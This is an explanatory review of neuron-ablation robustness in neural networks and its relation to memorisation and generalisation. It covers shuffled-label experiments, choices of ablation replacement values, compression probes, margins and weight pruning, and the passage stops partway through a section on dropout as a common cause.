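# Robustness to neuron ablation and generalisation in neural networks

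## How ablation robustness and generalisation are measured

Neuron ablation means switching off parts of a trained artificial neural network and seeing how well the rest works without them. Morcos and Barrett (2018), in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, trace their version of the method to neuroscience experiments on the effects of damage. Some networks still classify most images correctly with half their neurons off, while others fail after losing far fewer. Experiments since 2018 have found that the more robust networks also tend to generalise, meaning that they do well on examples they never saw in training. Measurements of both robustness and generalisation depend on choices that are easy to overlook.

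### Units and activations

A neural network is a chain of layers, each made up of many neurons. Each neuron multiplies the previous layer's outputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. In most image classifiers this function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result is the neuron's activation. Activations change with every input, whereas the weights stay the same after training.

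In a fully connected layer, each neuron produces one activation per input. A convolutional layer, common in image recognition, instead slides a small filter across the image to produce a grid of activations, called a feature map or channel. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues launched this line of research with *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (2018), in which they use "unit" to mean either a single neuron in a fully connected layer or a whole feature map in a convolutional one. The "single directions" of the title also include weighted mixtures of units. If a layer's activations are a point in a space with one axis per unit, each unit is a direction along an axis, and a weighted mixture of units is a direction at an angle to the axes.

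### Generalisation and memorisation

CIFAR-10, a standard test bed, is a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. Researchers train the network on one part, the training set, by adjusting the weights until the network's answers match the correct labels. They hold back the rest as a test set.

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, set out the usual definitions. The empirical error is the share of training examples that the network gets wrong. The true risk is the probability that it gets a fresh example wrong, assuming that the fresh example comes from the same distribution as the training data. Nobody can calculate the true risk directly, because nobody knows the distribution, so experimenters estimate it from the test set. The generalisation gap is then:

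*generalisation gap = error on unseen data − error on training data*

A network that classifies every training image correctly and misclassifies 14% of the test images has a generalisation gap of 14 percentage points. A network that guesses at random on both sets has a gap of about zero, so a small gap does not by itself mean that a network is good. This is rarely a problem in these experiments because most of the networks fit their training data almost perfectly, which makes the gap almost equal to the test error.

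Memorisation is fitting training examples in a way that does not carry over to unseen ones. With ordinary data it is hard to tell how much of a network's training accuracy comes from memorisation, because a network that recognises cats and a network that has stored every cat picture give the same answers on the training set. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues avoided this problem in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) by replacing the labels with random ones, so that one photograph of a ship might be labelled "frog" and another "truck". No rule connects the pictures to these labels, so a network can only get the training set right by memorising it.

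Networks can fit random labels very well. An Inception-type convolutional network with about 1.6 million weights reached 100% training accuracy and 85.75% test accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the true labels. With random labels, it again reached 100% training accuracy, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, about what guessing among ten classes would give. Random labels lengthened training by only a small constant factor. On ImageNet, which is much larger and has 1,000 categories, a network fitted over 95% of roughly a million random labels.

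Randomising labels is useful in ablation research because it lets experimenters vary how much a network memorises without changing the images, architecture or training method. Zhang and colleagues gave each label a set probability of being replaced by a class drawn at random, so on CIFAR-10 about one in ten "corrupted" labels is still correct by chance. Morcos and colleagues instead shuffled a chosen fraction of the labels among the images, which kept the number of examples in each class the same. When only some labels are corrupted, Zhang and colleagues found that a network learns the signal that remains in the labels and also fits the noise by brute force.

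### The ablation test, step by step

The test needs no further training. In the version that Morcos and colleagues used, it runs as follows:

1. Take a trained network and measure its accuracy with every unit working.
2. Put the units in a random order.
3. Fix the activation of the first unit to zero for every input, then do the same to the second, and so on, leaving earlier units off.
4. Record the accuracy as the fraction of ablated units grows.
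5. Repeat with new random orders (they used ten) and average the results.

Averaging matters because a single order may happen to hit several important units early. The result is a cumulative ablation curve, which starts at the intact network's accuracy and ends at chance once no unit in the final layers responds to the input any more. To compare many networks, researchers usually reduce each curve to one number, the area under it (AUC). Here is an invented example with two networks and ten classes:

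| Share of units ablated | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A, accuracy | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| Network B, accuracy | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.44 |

The area is the sum of the averages of each pair of neighbouring accuracies, multiplied by the width of the step (0.25). For network A this is 0.25 × (0.975 + 0.900 + 0.675 + 0.300), or about 0.71. For network B it is 0.25 × (0.850 + 0.525 + 0.250 + 0.125), or about 0.44, so network A has the higher ablation robustness.

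Two networks can have the same score even if they lose accuracy at different stages of ablation. A third network with accuracies of 1.00, 0.80, 0.77, 0.73 and 0.10 would also score 0.71, although it loses a fifth of its accuracy in the first step, where network A loses a twentieth. Raw scores are also not comparable between datasets with different numbers of classes, because accuracy from guessing depends on the number of classes. On a ten-class problem, a network that collapsed at the first ablation would still score about 0.10, because guessing is right one time in ten.

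Many studies use a rank correlation to test whether networks' AUCs and generalisation gaps are related. A rank correlation compares only the order in which two measures place the networks, and it runs from 1 (same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (reversed order). Kendall's tau, one common version, is the share of pairs of networks that both measures order the same way minus the share that they order oppositely. If two measures order 36 of the 45 pairs among ten networks the same way and the other nine oppositely, tau is 0.6.

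### Which accuracy, and which layers

Morcos and colleagues measured accuracy on the training set. A network trained on fully shuffled labels is at chance on the test set even before ablation, so its test curve would be flat and would not show how robust the network is. On the training set, all the networks start close to 100%, so any difference between the curves comes from how accuracy falls during ablation.

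Even when every label is correct, the area under a test accuracy curve depends partly on the network's starting accuracy. Suppose one network starts at 90% on the test set and another at 60%, and both lose the same proportion of their accuracy at every step. The first network's area will be 1.5 times as large only because it started higher. A study that correlated this area with generalisation would partly be correlating test accuracy with itself. Dividing each curve by its starting value removes most of the problem.

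The choice of layers matters just as much. Morcos and colleagues ablated units in all layers of their small fully connected network for handwritten digits, but only in the last three layers of their convolutional networks. In *Detecting Memorization in ReLU Networks*, Collins, Bigdeli and Süsstrunk (2018) similarly ablated the final three convolutional layers, which had 512 channels each.

How robust a network appears can depend on which layer is ablated. Cheney, Schrimpf and Kreiman (2017), in *On the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*, damaged one layer at a time in AlexNet, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. Removing 30% of the units in the first convolutional layer reduced performance by over 70% on average, and removing half reduced it by over 95%. In the second to fifth convolutional layers, accuracy fell roughly linearly as more units were removed.

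Pooling all the layers does not resolve the issue, because layers differ in width. The CIFAR-10 network of Morcos and colleagues has 64 units in its first layer and 512 in each of its last three, which together hold 1,536 of the network's 2,816 units. Units drawn at random from the whole network would mostly come from late layers, but the few early units among them might cause most of the damage.

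### What value replaces the activation

Ablation is supposed to stop a unit from passing on information about the input, and fixing the unit's output at any constant does that. But the layers downstream still compute with that constant. Morcos and colleagues point out that a value the unit almost never takes could severely reduce performance even if the unit's information was unimportant.

In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, setting ablated units to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their average activation over the training set, computed separately for each position in the feature map. The experiments therefore used zero throughout. A likely explanation is that ReLU units output exactly zero for many inputs, so later layers often receive zeros during training, while the average may be a value that hardly ever occurs. For example, a unit that outputs 0 for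 half the images and 10 for the other half has an average of 5, which it never outputs.

In language models the order can be reversed. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of harm. "Deletion" is the loss of the information the component carried. "Spoofing" is the harm done by the replacement value, which can make later layers treat the input as a different one or give them a combination of signals that never occurred in training. To isolate deletion, they search for the constant replacement value that harms the model least. No replacement that ignores the input can do less harm on average, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants, and its average harm can't be lower than that of the best constant in the mixture.

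They tested this on GPT-2, a small language model, using sentences in which the model has to work out which of two people receives an object. Setting a typical component to zero did about nine times as much damage as setting it to the best constant, and setting it to its average did about three times as much. Most of the measured damage was therefore spoofing, and zeroing caused more of it than averaging did. The probable reason, given by Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, is that activations in these models are seldom zero, so zeroing may put the model in a state unlike those it encountered in training. If accuracy then drops, an experimenter cannot tell whether the unit was important or the unfamiliar state disrupted the model.

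Another method, counterfactual ablation, replaces a neuron's activation with its value from a run of the same model on a slightly altered input, such as the same sum with one number changed. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) compared this method with using zeros or averages in a model with 32 billion parameters. They replaced the activations of the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most for one task and measured accuracy on related tasks. On language tasks, accuracy fell by 19.6 points with counterfactual values, 8.5 with zeros and 6.2 with averages. On formal reasoning tasks, it fell by 32.9, 6.2 and 8.0 points respectively. Han and colleagues warn that zeros and averages can push activations out of distribution. Counterfactual values avoid this, but they also steer the model towards a specific wrong answer, which explains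 the larger drops. Li and Janson count counterfactual ablation as only partial because the replacement values still depend on the input.

The size of an accuracy drop depends heavily on the replacement value, but which ablations cause the larger drops seems to depend on it less. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) ran many ablations on five language models, using both zeros and averages as replacement values. The accuracy drops under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97 when they removed large components, and 0.80 to 0.86 for individual neurons in the comparable setting.

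In practice, robustness tests should compare networks only under the same replacement value. Even then, if memorising networks react worse than others to unfamiliar activations, part of their apparent fragility could come from this reaction (spoofing) rather than from depending on more of their units.

### Pruning, noise and dropout

Several other techniques also damage or disable parts of a network, and papers sometimes discuss them together with ablation.

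A network that tolerates heavy weight pruning will not necessarily tolerate heavy unit ablation. Pruning removes individual connections, normally those that matter least, and is usually done to make a network smaller and reduce the computation it needs. Ablating a unit removes everything the unit sends onwards. Cheney and colleagues compared the two kinds of damage, choosing weights and units at random. Removing half of the weights leading into AlexNet's first convolutional layer cut accuracy from 79.1% to 26.9%, whereas removing half of the units reduced it to almost zero. In nearly every layer, and at nearly every proportion removed, losing units reduced accuracy more than losing the same share of weights. They suggest that a unit with some of its weights missing can still carry part of its original signal.

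Adding noise disturbs many parts of a network slightly without removing any. Cheney and colleagues added noise to the weights. Morcos and colleagues added it to the activations, scaled to how much each unit normally varies. They did this because ablating units one by one tests only directions in activation space that correspond to single units, while random noise also tests directions that combine several units.

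Dropout resembles ablation most closely because it also switches off random units. It does so at each training step, while the weights can still adapt, and the finished network runs with all its units on. Ablation switches units off after training, when the weights can no longer compensate. A network trained with dropout has already adapted to missing units, so a high score on the ablation test may partly reflect that training.

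## Experiments that force networks to memorise

A network can only fit fully shuffled labels by memorising them, so comparing it with one trained on the true labels is the most direct test of whether memorisation makes networks fragile. Morcos and colleagues expected that it would. Thousands of unrelated answers take a longer description than a rule, so storing them should take up more of a network's capacity, and switching off a random unit should be more likely to destroy information the network uses.

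### Ablation and noise after training on shuffled labels

Morcos and colleagues tested three kinds of network: a small fully connected network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits; an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10; and a 50-layer residual network, a convolutional design with shortcuts that skip layers, trained on ImageNet. They trained versions of each with different fractions of the labels shuffled, then ran their cumulative ablation test on each version and measured accuracy on the training set. On ImageNet, they counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the network's top five guesses.

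In all three cases, the networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy faster than those trained on true labels. However, a network trained with more shuffled labels was sometimes more robust than one trained with fewer. The experiment therefore supports a difference between some forced memorisation and none more strongly than it supports a steady increase in fragility with more memorisation. Morcos and colleagues published the results as curves and gave no single number for the size of the gap.

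Morcos and colleagues also ran their noise test on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, increasing the Gaussian noise (random values from a bell curve) step by step. They scaled the noise to each unit's normal variation, because otherwise a network with large activations would look robust simply because the noise was small by comparison. The networks trained on shuffled labels were again more sensitive, and this time the difference was consistent.

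Ren, Luo and Li (2026), in *APEX*, found much the same with a similar test. They added noise to the activations of ResNet-18, a smaller residual network, and measured each image's "escape noise", the lowest noise level at which the network gives its original prediction at most half the time. On CIFAR-10, the average escape noise fell steadily as the share of random labels in the training set rose, and other combinations of dataset and network behaved similarly. When they added noise to the input images or the weights instead, they found no consistent relationship with the share of random labels, so memorising networks may not be more fragile under every kind of damage. Ren and colleagues used the same amount of noise for every unit, so differences in activation size could explain some of their result. This objection applies less to Morcos and colleagues, who scaled their noise.

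### Compressing activations instead of deleting units

Collins and colleagues repeated the random ablation test on CIFAR-10 networks trained with different levels of label randomisation. The test again separated the networks that had memorised more from those that had memorised less, but less sharply than their own method, which compresses a layer's activations using non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF).

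The method starts by running a batch of images through the network and writing one layer's activations as a table *A*, with a column for each unit and a row for each image (or, in a convolutional layer, for each position in each image). After a ReLU, no entry is negative. NMF then looks for two smaller tables, also without negative entries, whose product is as close as possible to the original:

*A ≈ UV*

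*V* contains *k* patterns of activation across the units, and *U* gives the amount of each pattern needed to rebuild each row. Collins and colleagues replaced the real activations with this approximation, ran the rest of the network as usual and recorded its accuracy. They repeated this for a range of values of *k* and measured the area under the curve of accuracy against *k*. A large area means the network works well even when its activations are reduced to a few patterns.

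Each batch contained images from a single class. A network that has learned what ships have in common should activate similar sets of units in its deeper layers for fifty different ships, so a few patterns should be enough to describe all the activations. If the network has instead memorised the images individually, each one may activate a different set of units, and a few patterns will describe the activations badly. In the deeper layers, networks trained on more randomised labels tolerated this compression less well.

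NMF's advantage comes partly from not allowing negative numbers. Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard compression method, does allow them, so patterns can cancel each other out. PCA preserved enough information for good accuracy at small values of *k* even in memorising networks, which made it worse at telling the networks apart. NMF was also more sensitive than PCA on clothing images, photographs of house numbers and recordings of city sounds. But if Collins and colleagues grouped the images by their randomised labels, a batch for "ship" would also have contained frogs and trucks. Such a batch is harder to compress because the pictures have less in common, which could explain part of the sharper separation.

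Collins and colleagues also compressed one layer at a time in 60 CIFAR-10 networks, ten for each level of randomisation. Up to about the sixth of the eleven convolutional layers, all the networks except those with fully random labels behaved alike. From there to the tenth layer, the networks with more random labels were less robust to compression. In the eleventh, images with the same label clustered together, as they must for the network to classify them correctly. In the networks with fully random labels, this whole sequence occurred in earlier layers.

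This may help explain why the curves of Morcos and colleagues were not perfectly ordered. They ablated only the last three layers of their convolutional networks, and a network trained on fully random labels may do more of its memorising in earlier layers. The ablation result also depends on the damage being random, since Collins and colleagues found that removing the main NMF or PCA directions hurt the networks trained on true labels more.

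### What memorising networks retain

In *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025) tested whether networks trained on shuffled labels contain more than memorised answers. They used a probe, a simple classifier that makes its own prediction from a layer's activations. They trained eight combinations of network and dataset, mostly to near-perfect training accuracy, with "corruption degrees" from 0% to 100% and three runs of each. The corruption degree is the chance that each label is redrawn at random, so a degree of 80% leaves about 72% of the labels wrong when there are ten classes.

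For each class, their probe takes the activations of all training images with that label, whether or not the label is corrupted, and finds the directions that account for 99% of the variation in those activations. These directions define a subspace through the origin. The probe then assigns a new image to the class whose subspace makes the smallest angle with the image's activations. It uses only the images and corrupted labels that the network was trained on.

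At 80% corruption, the networks and probes had the following accuracies on test images with true labels. The probe accuracies are for each network's best layer.

| Network and dataset | Network | Probe using corrupted labels | Probe using true labels | Same design trained on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 32.1% | 83.4% | 95.8% | 97.9% |
| Convolutional, Fashion-MNIST | 25.6% | 73.9% | 79.9% | 90.7% |
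| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 20.0% | 43.9% | 65.8% | 80.0% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 18.3% | 29.3% | 43.7% | 75.0% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 3.4% | 5.0% | 15.0% | 36.8% |

The probe also beat the network in every other case with partly corrupted labels except ResNet-18 at 20% corruption, where the probe was 0.3 points worse. These figures slightly overstate the probe's accuracy, because Ketha and Ramaswamy chose the best layer by its test accuracy.

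This is possible largely because the correct class is still the most common one under each label. At 80% corruption with ten classes, 28% of the images labelled "ship" are ships, while each of the other nine classes supplies only 8%. A method that summarises all the images with a given label can therefore still pick up the correct class, whereas the network has been trained until it also fits the wrong labels. Other simple probes, including one that compares an image with the average of each class, performed about as well.

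It is less clear how much of this ability the network learned. Ketha and Ramaswamy also applied the probe to untrained networks with random weights. Except at low levels of corruption, these probes were more accurate than the trained networks. In most cases, probing at least one layer of a trained network was more accurate still, which suggests that training on corrupted labels had added something useful. But the fully connected MNIST network at 80% corruption was an exception, so its rise in accuracy from 32% to 83% is poor evidence that it learned a general rule. The probe may mainly have been using structure already present in the digit images.

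In a follow-up, *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026) tracked the same probe during training. Early on, its accuracy usually rose with the network's test accuracy. After the peak, the network's accuracy fell a lot, while the probe's accuracy in the best layers fell less and levelled off higher. The researchers then built a simpler probe with one direction per class and copied those directions into the network's output weights. In most cases this improved test accuracy without further training. ResNet-18 was again an exception, and the edit reduced its accuracy at lower levels of corruption. Where the edit worked, the last hidden layer still held information that the original output weights used poorly.

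Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, provide a cleaner case, because the correct rule is known exactly. They trained two-layer networks to add numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. In networks that learn this task, each neuron's weights form a wave as the input number increases. Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights. Even after training with 80% wrong labels, the filtered network had near-perfect test accuracy, although the intact network's answers were heavily corrupted. The removed frequencies mostly carried the memorised labels.

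Liu and Lu also tried to divide the neurons into a group that generalises and a group that memorises. Keeping only the first group improved test accuracy less than filtering frequencies did, because the rule and the memorised labels were spread across many of the same neurons. If this also holds for image classifiers, ablating a unit will usually damage both generalisation and memorisation.

It also makes the ablation curves for partly shuffled data harder to interpret. If a network trained with half its labels wrong loses training accuracy quickly during ablation, it may be losing only the wrong labels it memorised, or it may also be failing on the correctly labelled images. The curves of Morcos and colleagues combine the two groups of images, so they cannot distinguish these cases, but separate curves for each group would.

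Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, examined what networks trained on fully random labels do with images that were not in their training data. They trained 20 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with the true labels, 20 with random labels and 20 with the images replaced by random pixels. Within each group, the networks had the same training data and differed only in their random starting weights.

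The networks trained on true labels mostly agreed on both training and test images. Those trained on random labels came to agree almost perfectly on the training images, because they had all memorised the same answers. On test images, they became more confident during training but also disagreed more, and their accuracy stayed near chance. The label a network gave a particular test image depended on its starting weights, and across many starts every label was about equally likely. The networks would have agreed if they had each copied the label of the most similar training image, using the same measure of similarity.

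Even so, training on random labels does not leave a network's internal features random. At 100% corruption, Ketha and Ramaswamy's fully connected MNIST network performed at chance on the test set, but a probe using the true labels reached 95% accuracy on its last hidden layer. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) similarly found that networks learn properties of the images during such training, and that this can help or hurt later training on new data. Fragility under ablation therefore doesn't show that a network has learned nothing general.

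### Other differences between the networks

Shuffling changes only the labels in the training data, but the trained networks differ in several ways besides how much they have memorised, and some of these differences could affect ablation robustness.

Random labels are harder to fit. Attri and Guth measured how many passes through the training set their networks needed to reach 95% training accuracy. With *n* training images, the results followed the formula:

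*passes needed = a + b/n*

With a fixed batch size and learning rate, *b* was between 72,000 and 78,000 in all three groups, while *a* was 10.3 for true labels and 34.7 for random ones. This gives about 12 passes through the full set of 50,000 images with true labels and 36 with random labels. These figures are rough because each measurement came from a single training run. Random labels also required wider networks as the dataset grew.

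Morcos and colleagues trained all their CIFAR-10 networks for 100 passes, so the total length of training doesn't explain their result. But a network that fits its labels sooner trains for more passes after fitting them. This could matter because further training tends to widen a network's margins even after it classifies every example correctly. An image's margin is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class, so it measures how far the scores can shift before the answer changes.

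Margins also depend on the labels. Banburski, De La Torre and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution of Classification Margins*, trained one convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with true labels and another with random labels, and ranked each network's training images by margin. They divided the margins by the overall size of the weights, because doubling one layer's weights in a simple ReLU network doubles every score without changing any prediction. The network trained on true labels had larger normalised margins throughout the ranking.

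A network's raw margin is its corrected margin multiplied by the size of its weights, so a network with small corrected margins needs larger weights to reach the same training loss. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues found that AlexNet could memorise random labels on CIFAR-10, but not when they added weight decay, a penalty on large weights. However, their Inception and fully connected networks still memorised the labels with weight decay.

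Small margins could produce fragility by themselves. Suppose that removing a tenth of the units shifts the scores of two networks by the same proportion. More answers will change in the network with the smaller corrected margins, even if both spread their information over their units in the same way. The ablation test still detects memorisation whatever causes the fragility, but this possibility is a problem for the explanation that Morcos and colleagues proposed, in which memorising networks are fragile because they use more of their capacity. Testing that explanation would require comparing networks with similar margins but different amounts of memorisation.

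Memorising wrong labels may also differ from ordinary overfitting. With shuffled labels, two nearly identical photographs of the same ship can have different labels, and the network has to separate them. A network that overfits correctly labelled data rarely has to do this. It may rely on accidental details, such as the background of a photograph, but these details still predict the correct labels in the training set. *Reason to Rote* (2025) studied models trained on reasoning tasks with some wrong labels. The models fitted the wrong labels largely by reusing the mechanisms that produced their correct answers, and the paper calls this benign compared with overfitting that harms generalisation. In contrast, the test accuracy of the memorising image classifiers fell sharply.

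For networks trained on ImageNet and CIFAR-100 without shuffled labels, Ren and colleagues compared each image's escape noise with its memorisation score, which measures how much a network's chance of classifying an image correctly depends on having that image in its training set. Predictions for images with high scores changed at much lower noise levels, so the link between memorisation and fragility also appears with ordinary labels. But this compares images within a network, and unusual images may simply lie closer to a decision boundary. Testing whether networks that overfit more are also more fragile overall requires comparing many networks trained on the same correctly labelled data, as Morcos and colleagues did.

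## Comparisons across many trained networks

Networks trained on the same correctly labelled images can generalise very differently, depending on their random starting weights and their hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training. If ablation robustness reflects ordinary overfitting as well as forced memorisation, the networks that do best on new images should also be the most robust. Whether this holds can depend on which hyperparameters the experimenters vary.

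### Random ablation with correct labels

Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 with its original labels. The networks differed only in their random starting weights, the order of the training images and the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each training step. The researchers varied the learning rate to get a wide range of generalisation. During random ablation, the five networks that generalised best kept more of their accuracy than the five that generalised worst.

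That comparison leaves out the 190 networks in between, so Morcos and colleagues also plotted every network's ablation AUC against its generalisation error. The networks fell into two clusters, one robust with low error and one fragile with high error. Two such clusters can produce a strong overall correlation even if robustness and error are unrelated within each cluster. They report that networks with higher error were also less robust within clusters, but they give no correlation coefficient for this.

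They suggest that the clusters may come from the limited range of solutions that training found. The learning rate could also be responsible, since it was the only hyperparameter that differed. If low and high learning rates lead to different clusters, the pattern could reflect two separate effects of the learning rate. Marking each network's learning rate on the plot would help show whether the clusters match the learning rates.

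In another experiment, Morcos and colleagues tried 96 combinations of learning rate and batch size (the number of images used in each training step) and trained two networks with each. Across these 192 networks, AUC and test accuracy had a Spearman correlation of 0.914. Spearman's coefficient is a rank correlation, like Kendall's tau, but is calculated as an ordinary correlation between the ranks.

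They then tested whether AUC could replace a test set for choosing hyperparameters. They repeatedly drew 48 of the 96 settings at random and chose the one with the highest AUC. That setting was the best of the 48 in 13% of draws, among the top five in 83% and among the top ten in 98%, compared with about 2%, 10% and 21% for a random choice. On average, the chosen model's test accuracy was only 1 percentage point below the best available. But when the chosen setting was in the top five, it was the best one only about 16% of the time, compared with 20% for a random choice among the five. AUC therefore helped rule out bad settings but did not help find the best of the good ones.

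Collins and colleagues found a weaker relationship in 96 CIFAR-10 networks that differed in batch size, weight decay and optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights). The AUC for random ablation had a Pearson correlation of −0.61 with test error, while the AUC for their compression method, NMF, had a correlation of −0.82. The paper gives the correlation for PCA as "-.064", which is probably a misprint for −0.64, because the text describes all three methods as correlated with error and ranks PCA second. Squaring the correlations shows that a straight-line fit accounts for 37% of the variation in test error for random ablation and 67% for NMF.

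The 0.914 and the −0.61 are different coefficients from networks that varied in different ways, so the contrast between them is not a failed replication. Part of the difference may come from how well the networks had fitted their training data.

### Networks that have not fitted their training data

In the shuffled-label experiments, all the ablation curves started from a training accuracy close to 100%. They may start much lower when experimenters vary the learning rate, because a network with an unsuitable rate may still misclassify many training images when training ends. Such a network will have a low test accuracy and a low AUC even if it has memorised nothing.

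Suppose a badly trained network classifies 70% of both the training and test images correctly, keeps that accuracy until three quarters of its units are off, and then falls to 10%. Its AUC, using the same five measurements as in the earlier example, is about 0.63. Network A in that example scored 0.71, even though it had lost half its accuracy by the time three quarters of its units were off. If network A also has higher test accuracy, this pair adds to the correlation between AUC and test accuracy for a reason unrelated to memorisation.

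If the study uses the generalisation gap instead, the same network is evidence against the link, because it has a low AUC and a gap of zero. Both the 192-network sweep and the 96-network comparison used test performance, so badly trained networks would have strengthened their correlations.

It is unclear whether either study corrected for this by dividing each curve by its starting value. In the plot of the 200 networks, Morcos and colleagues label the AUC "normalized" without explaining what they divided by. They may have used the starting accuracy, or the largest possible area, which would not correct for this. The plot for the 192 networks, the source of the 0.914, has no such label. Collins and colleagues describe no correction either.

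In *AL2*, El Helou, Dümbgen and Süsstrunk (2020) report figures that give an idea of how much the starting accuracy can matter. They trained eight networks on MNIST with 75% of the training labels wrong. Four used AL2, a gradually increasing penalty on large activations in the last layer before classification, and the other four did not. In each group, one network had no other regulariser (a method for reducing overfitting), one had weight decay, one dropout and one batch normalisation, which standardises activations within each batch of images.

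El Helou and colleagues describe the ablation curve as one of training accuracy, but their numbers only make sense if they scored the networks against the true labels. After 100 passes through the data, for example, the network with dropout alone had an AUC of 0.82. Its training loss (the penalty for errors that training is meant to reduce) was almost exactly that of a network that had learned the true classes and none of the wrong labels. Such a network matches only about a quarter of its training labels, so its AUC on those labels could not be close to 0.82. The curves must therefore start close to the networks' test accuracy.

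The last column of this table adjusts for that by subtracting 0.10, the accuracy of guessing, from both the AUC and the test accuracy, then dividing the first result by the second. This gives the average share of above-chance accuracy that a network keeps during ablation. All figures are for the end of training.

| Network | Test accuracy | AUC | Adjusted AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulariser | 25.8% | 0.15 | 0.33 |
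| Weight decay | 25.6% | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| Batch normalisation | 25.6% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Dropout | 55.4% | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| AL2 | 68.5% | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| AL2 and batch normalisation | 81.2% | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| AL2 and weight decay | 87.0% | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| AL2 and dropout | 91.7% | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Before the adjustment, the highest AUC is almost five times the lowest, and AUC almost always rises with test accuracy. Afterwards, the highest is only about 2.3 times the lowest. The three networks with the worst test accuracy are still clearly the most fragile, so the difference in robustness is real. But among the other five, robustness no longer follows test accuracy closely. The network with dropout alone is more robust than two networks with much better test accuracy, perhaps because dropout trained it to work with missing units.

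### Networks with equal training accuracy

Another solution is to train every network until it fits its training data. In *Estimating the Generalization in Deep Neural Networks via Sparsity*, Zhao and Zhang (2021) trained 80 VGG16 networks on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and all of them reached almost 100% training accuracy. They recommend dividing by training accuracy when it differs between networks.

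Their test removes units in a fixed order instead of at random. For each class, they rank the units in the last convolutional layer by how active they are on training images of that class. They then ablate the layer twice, once starting with the most active units and once with the least active, and measure accuracy on that class. Two numbers summarise the resulting curves:

*ζ = (a + M − b) / 2M*

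*κ = average distance between the two curves*

Here *M* is the number of units in the layer, *a* is the number removed, most active first, before accuracy falls to chance, and *b* is the number removed, least active first, when accuracy peaks. A small ζ or a large κ means the network relies on a few very active units to recognise the class.

Zhao and Zhang fitted a linear formula with these two numbers to the generalisation gaps of 72 of the networks. The formula's estimates had a Pearson correlation of 0.979 with the true gaps, compared with 0.75 for a similar formula based on margins. On the remaining eight networks, the typical error was about 5 percentage points for their formula and about 25 for the margin formula.

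This result is much stronger than any for random ablation, but it concerns a different property. In these experiments, networks that generalised better lost a class sooner when the most active units were ablated first, whereas under random ablation such networks last longer. The sample included networks trained with 0% to 100% of their labels randomised. This alone would produce a very wide range of generalisation gaps, and the correlation could be much lower among networks trained only on correct labels.

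Zhao and Zhang also trained five networks on ImageNet without corrupting any labels, and the correlation between ζ and the gap was 0.998. However, their training accuracies ranged from 73% to 98%, and training accuracy alone has a correlation of about 0.98 with the gap. Five networks are too few to tell whether ζ adds information beyond training accuracy.

### Pruning weights in 324 networks

The most detailed comparison with rival measures uses weight pruning instead of unit ablation, and a network that tolerates one may not tolerate the other.

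Kuhn, Lyle and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness to Pruning Predicts Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, trained 324 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with its original labels. They used every combination of three widths, three depths, three dropout rates (0, 0.2 and 0.5) and three strengths of weight decay, with and without data augmentation (training on shifted, cropped and flipped copies of the images). They trained two networks with each combination.

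Their measure, prunability, is the smallest fraction of weights that a network can keep without its training loss rising by more than 10%. They start by setting 98% of the weights to zero, without retraining, and then remove fewer and fewer until the loss is within the limit. A network that tolerates a lot of pruning therefore has a *low* prunability, which makes the name slightly confusing. A PAC-Bayes bound, a mathematical limit on the error of randomised networks, motivated the measure.

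Across all 324 networks, prunability and the generalisation gap had a Kendall's tau of 0.65 when Kuhn and colleagues removed the smallest weights first, and 0.58 when they removed weights at random. Networks that needed a larger fraction of their weights thus tended to generalise worse. The absolute number of weights left after pruning had a tau of only 0.04 with the gap, because larger networks kept more weights but often generalised better.

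Kuhn and colleagues compared prunability with two well-known kinds of measure, flatness and margins. A network is at a flat minimum if small changes to its weights barely raise its training loss. To measure flatness, they added random noise to every weight in proportion to its size, and found how much noise the network could take before its loss rose by 10%. This measure, random perturbation robustness, had a tau of 0.43. Some overlap between flatness and prunability is expected because pruning also changes the weights, and this measure shared more information with prunability than any other rival measure did. But pruning usually raised the training loss more than random changes of the same size to the same weights did.

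Normalised margins did best, with a tau of 0.81. This measure takes the distances between training images and the decision boundary at each layer, summarises each layer's distances with five statistics, and combines all the statistics in a linear formula. Fitting the formula requires a set of networks whose generalisation gaps are already known. This gives normalised margins an advantage over prunability, which can be calculated for a single network. The best single margin statistic had a tau of 0.63, about the same as prunability.

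### Dropout as a common cause

A tau for all 324 networks can mislead because it mixes the effects of five hyperparameters. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) give an example in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. Among their networks, a measure that captured only depth, and ranked networks of equal depth at random, would have a tau of 0.36 with the generalisation gap, even though it would contain no information about how well any particular network had learned.

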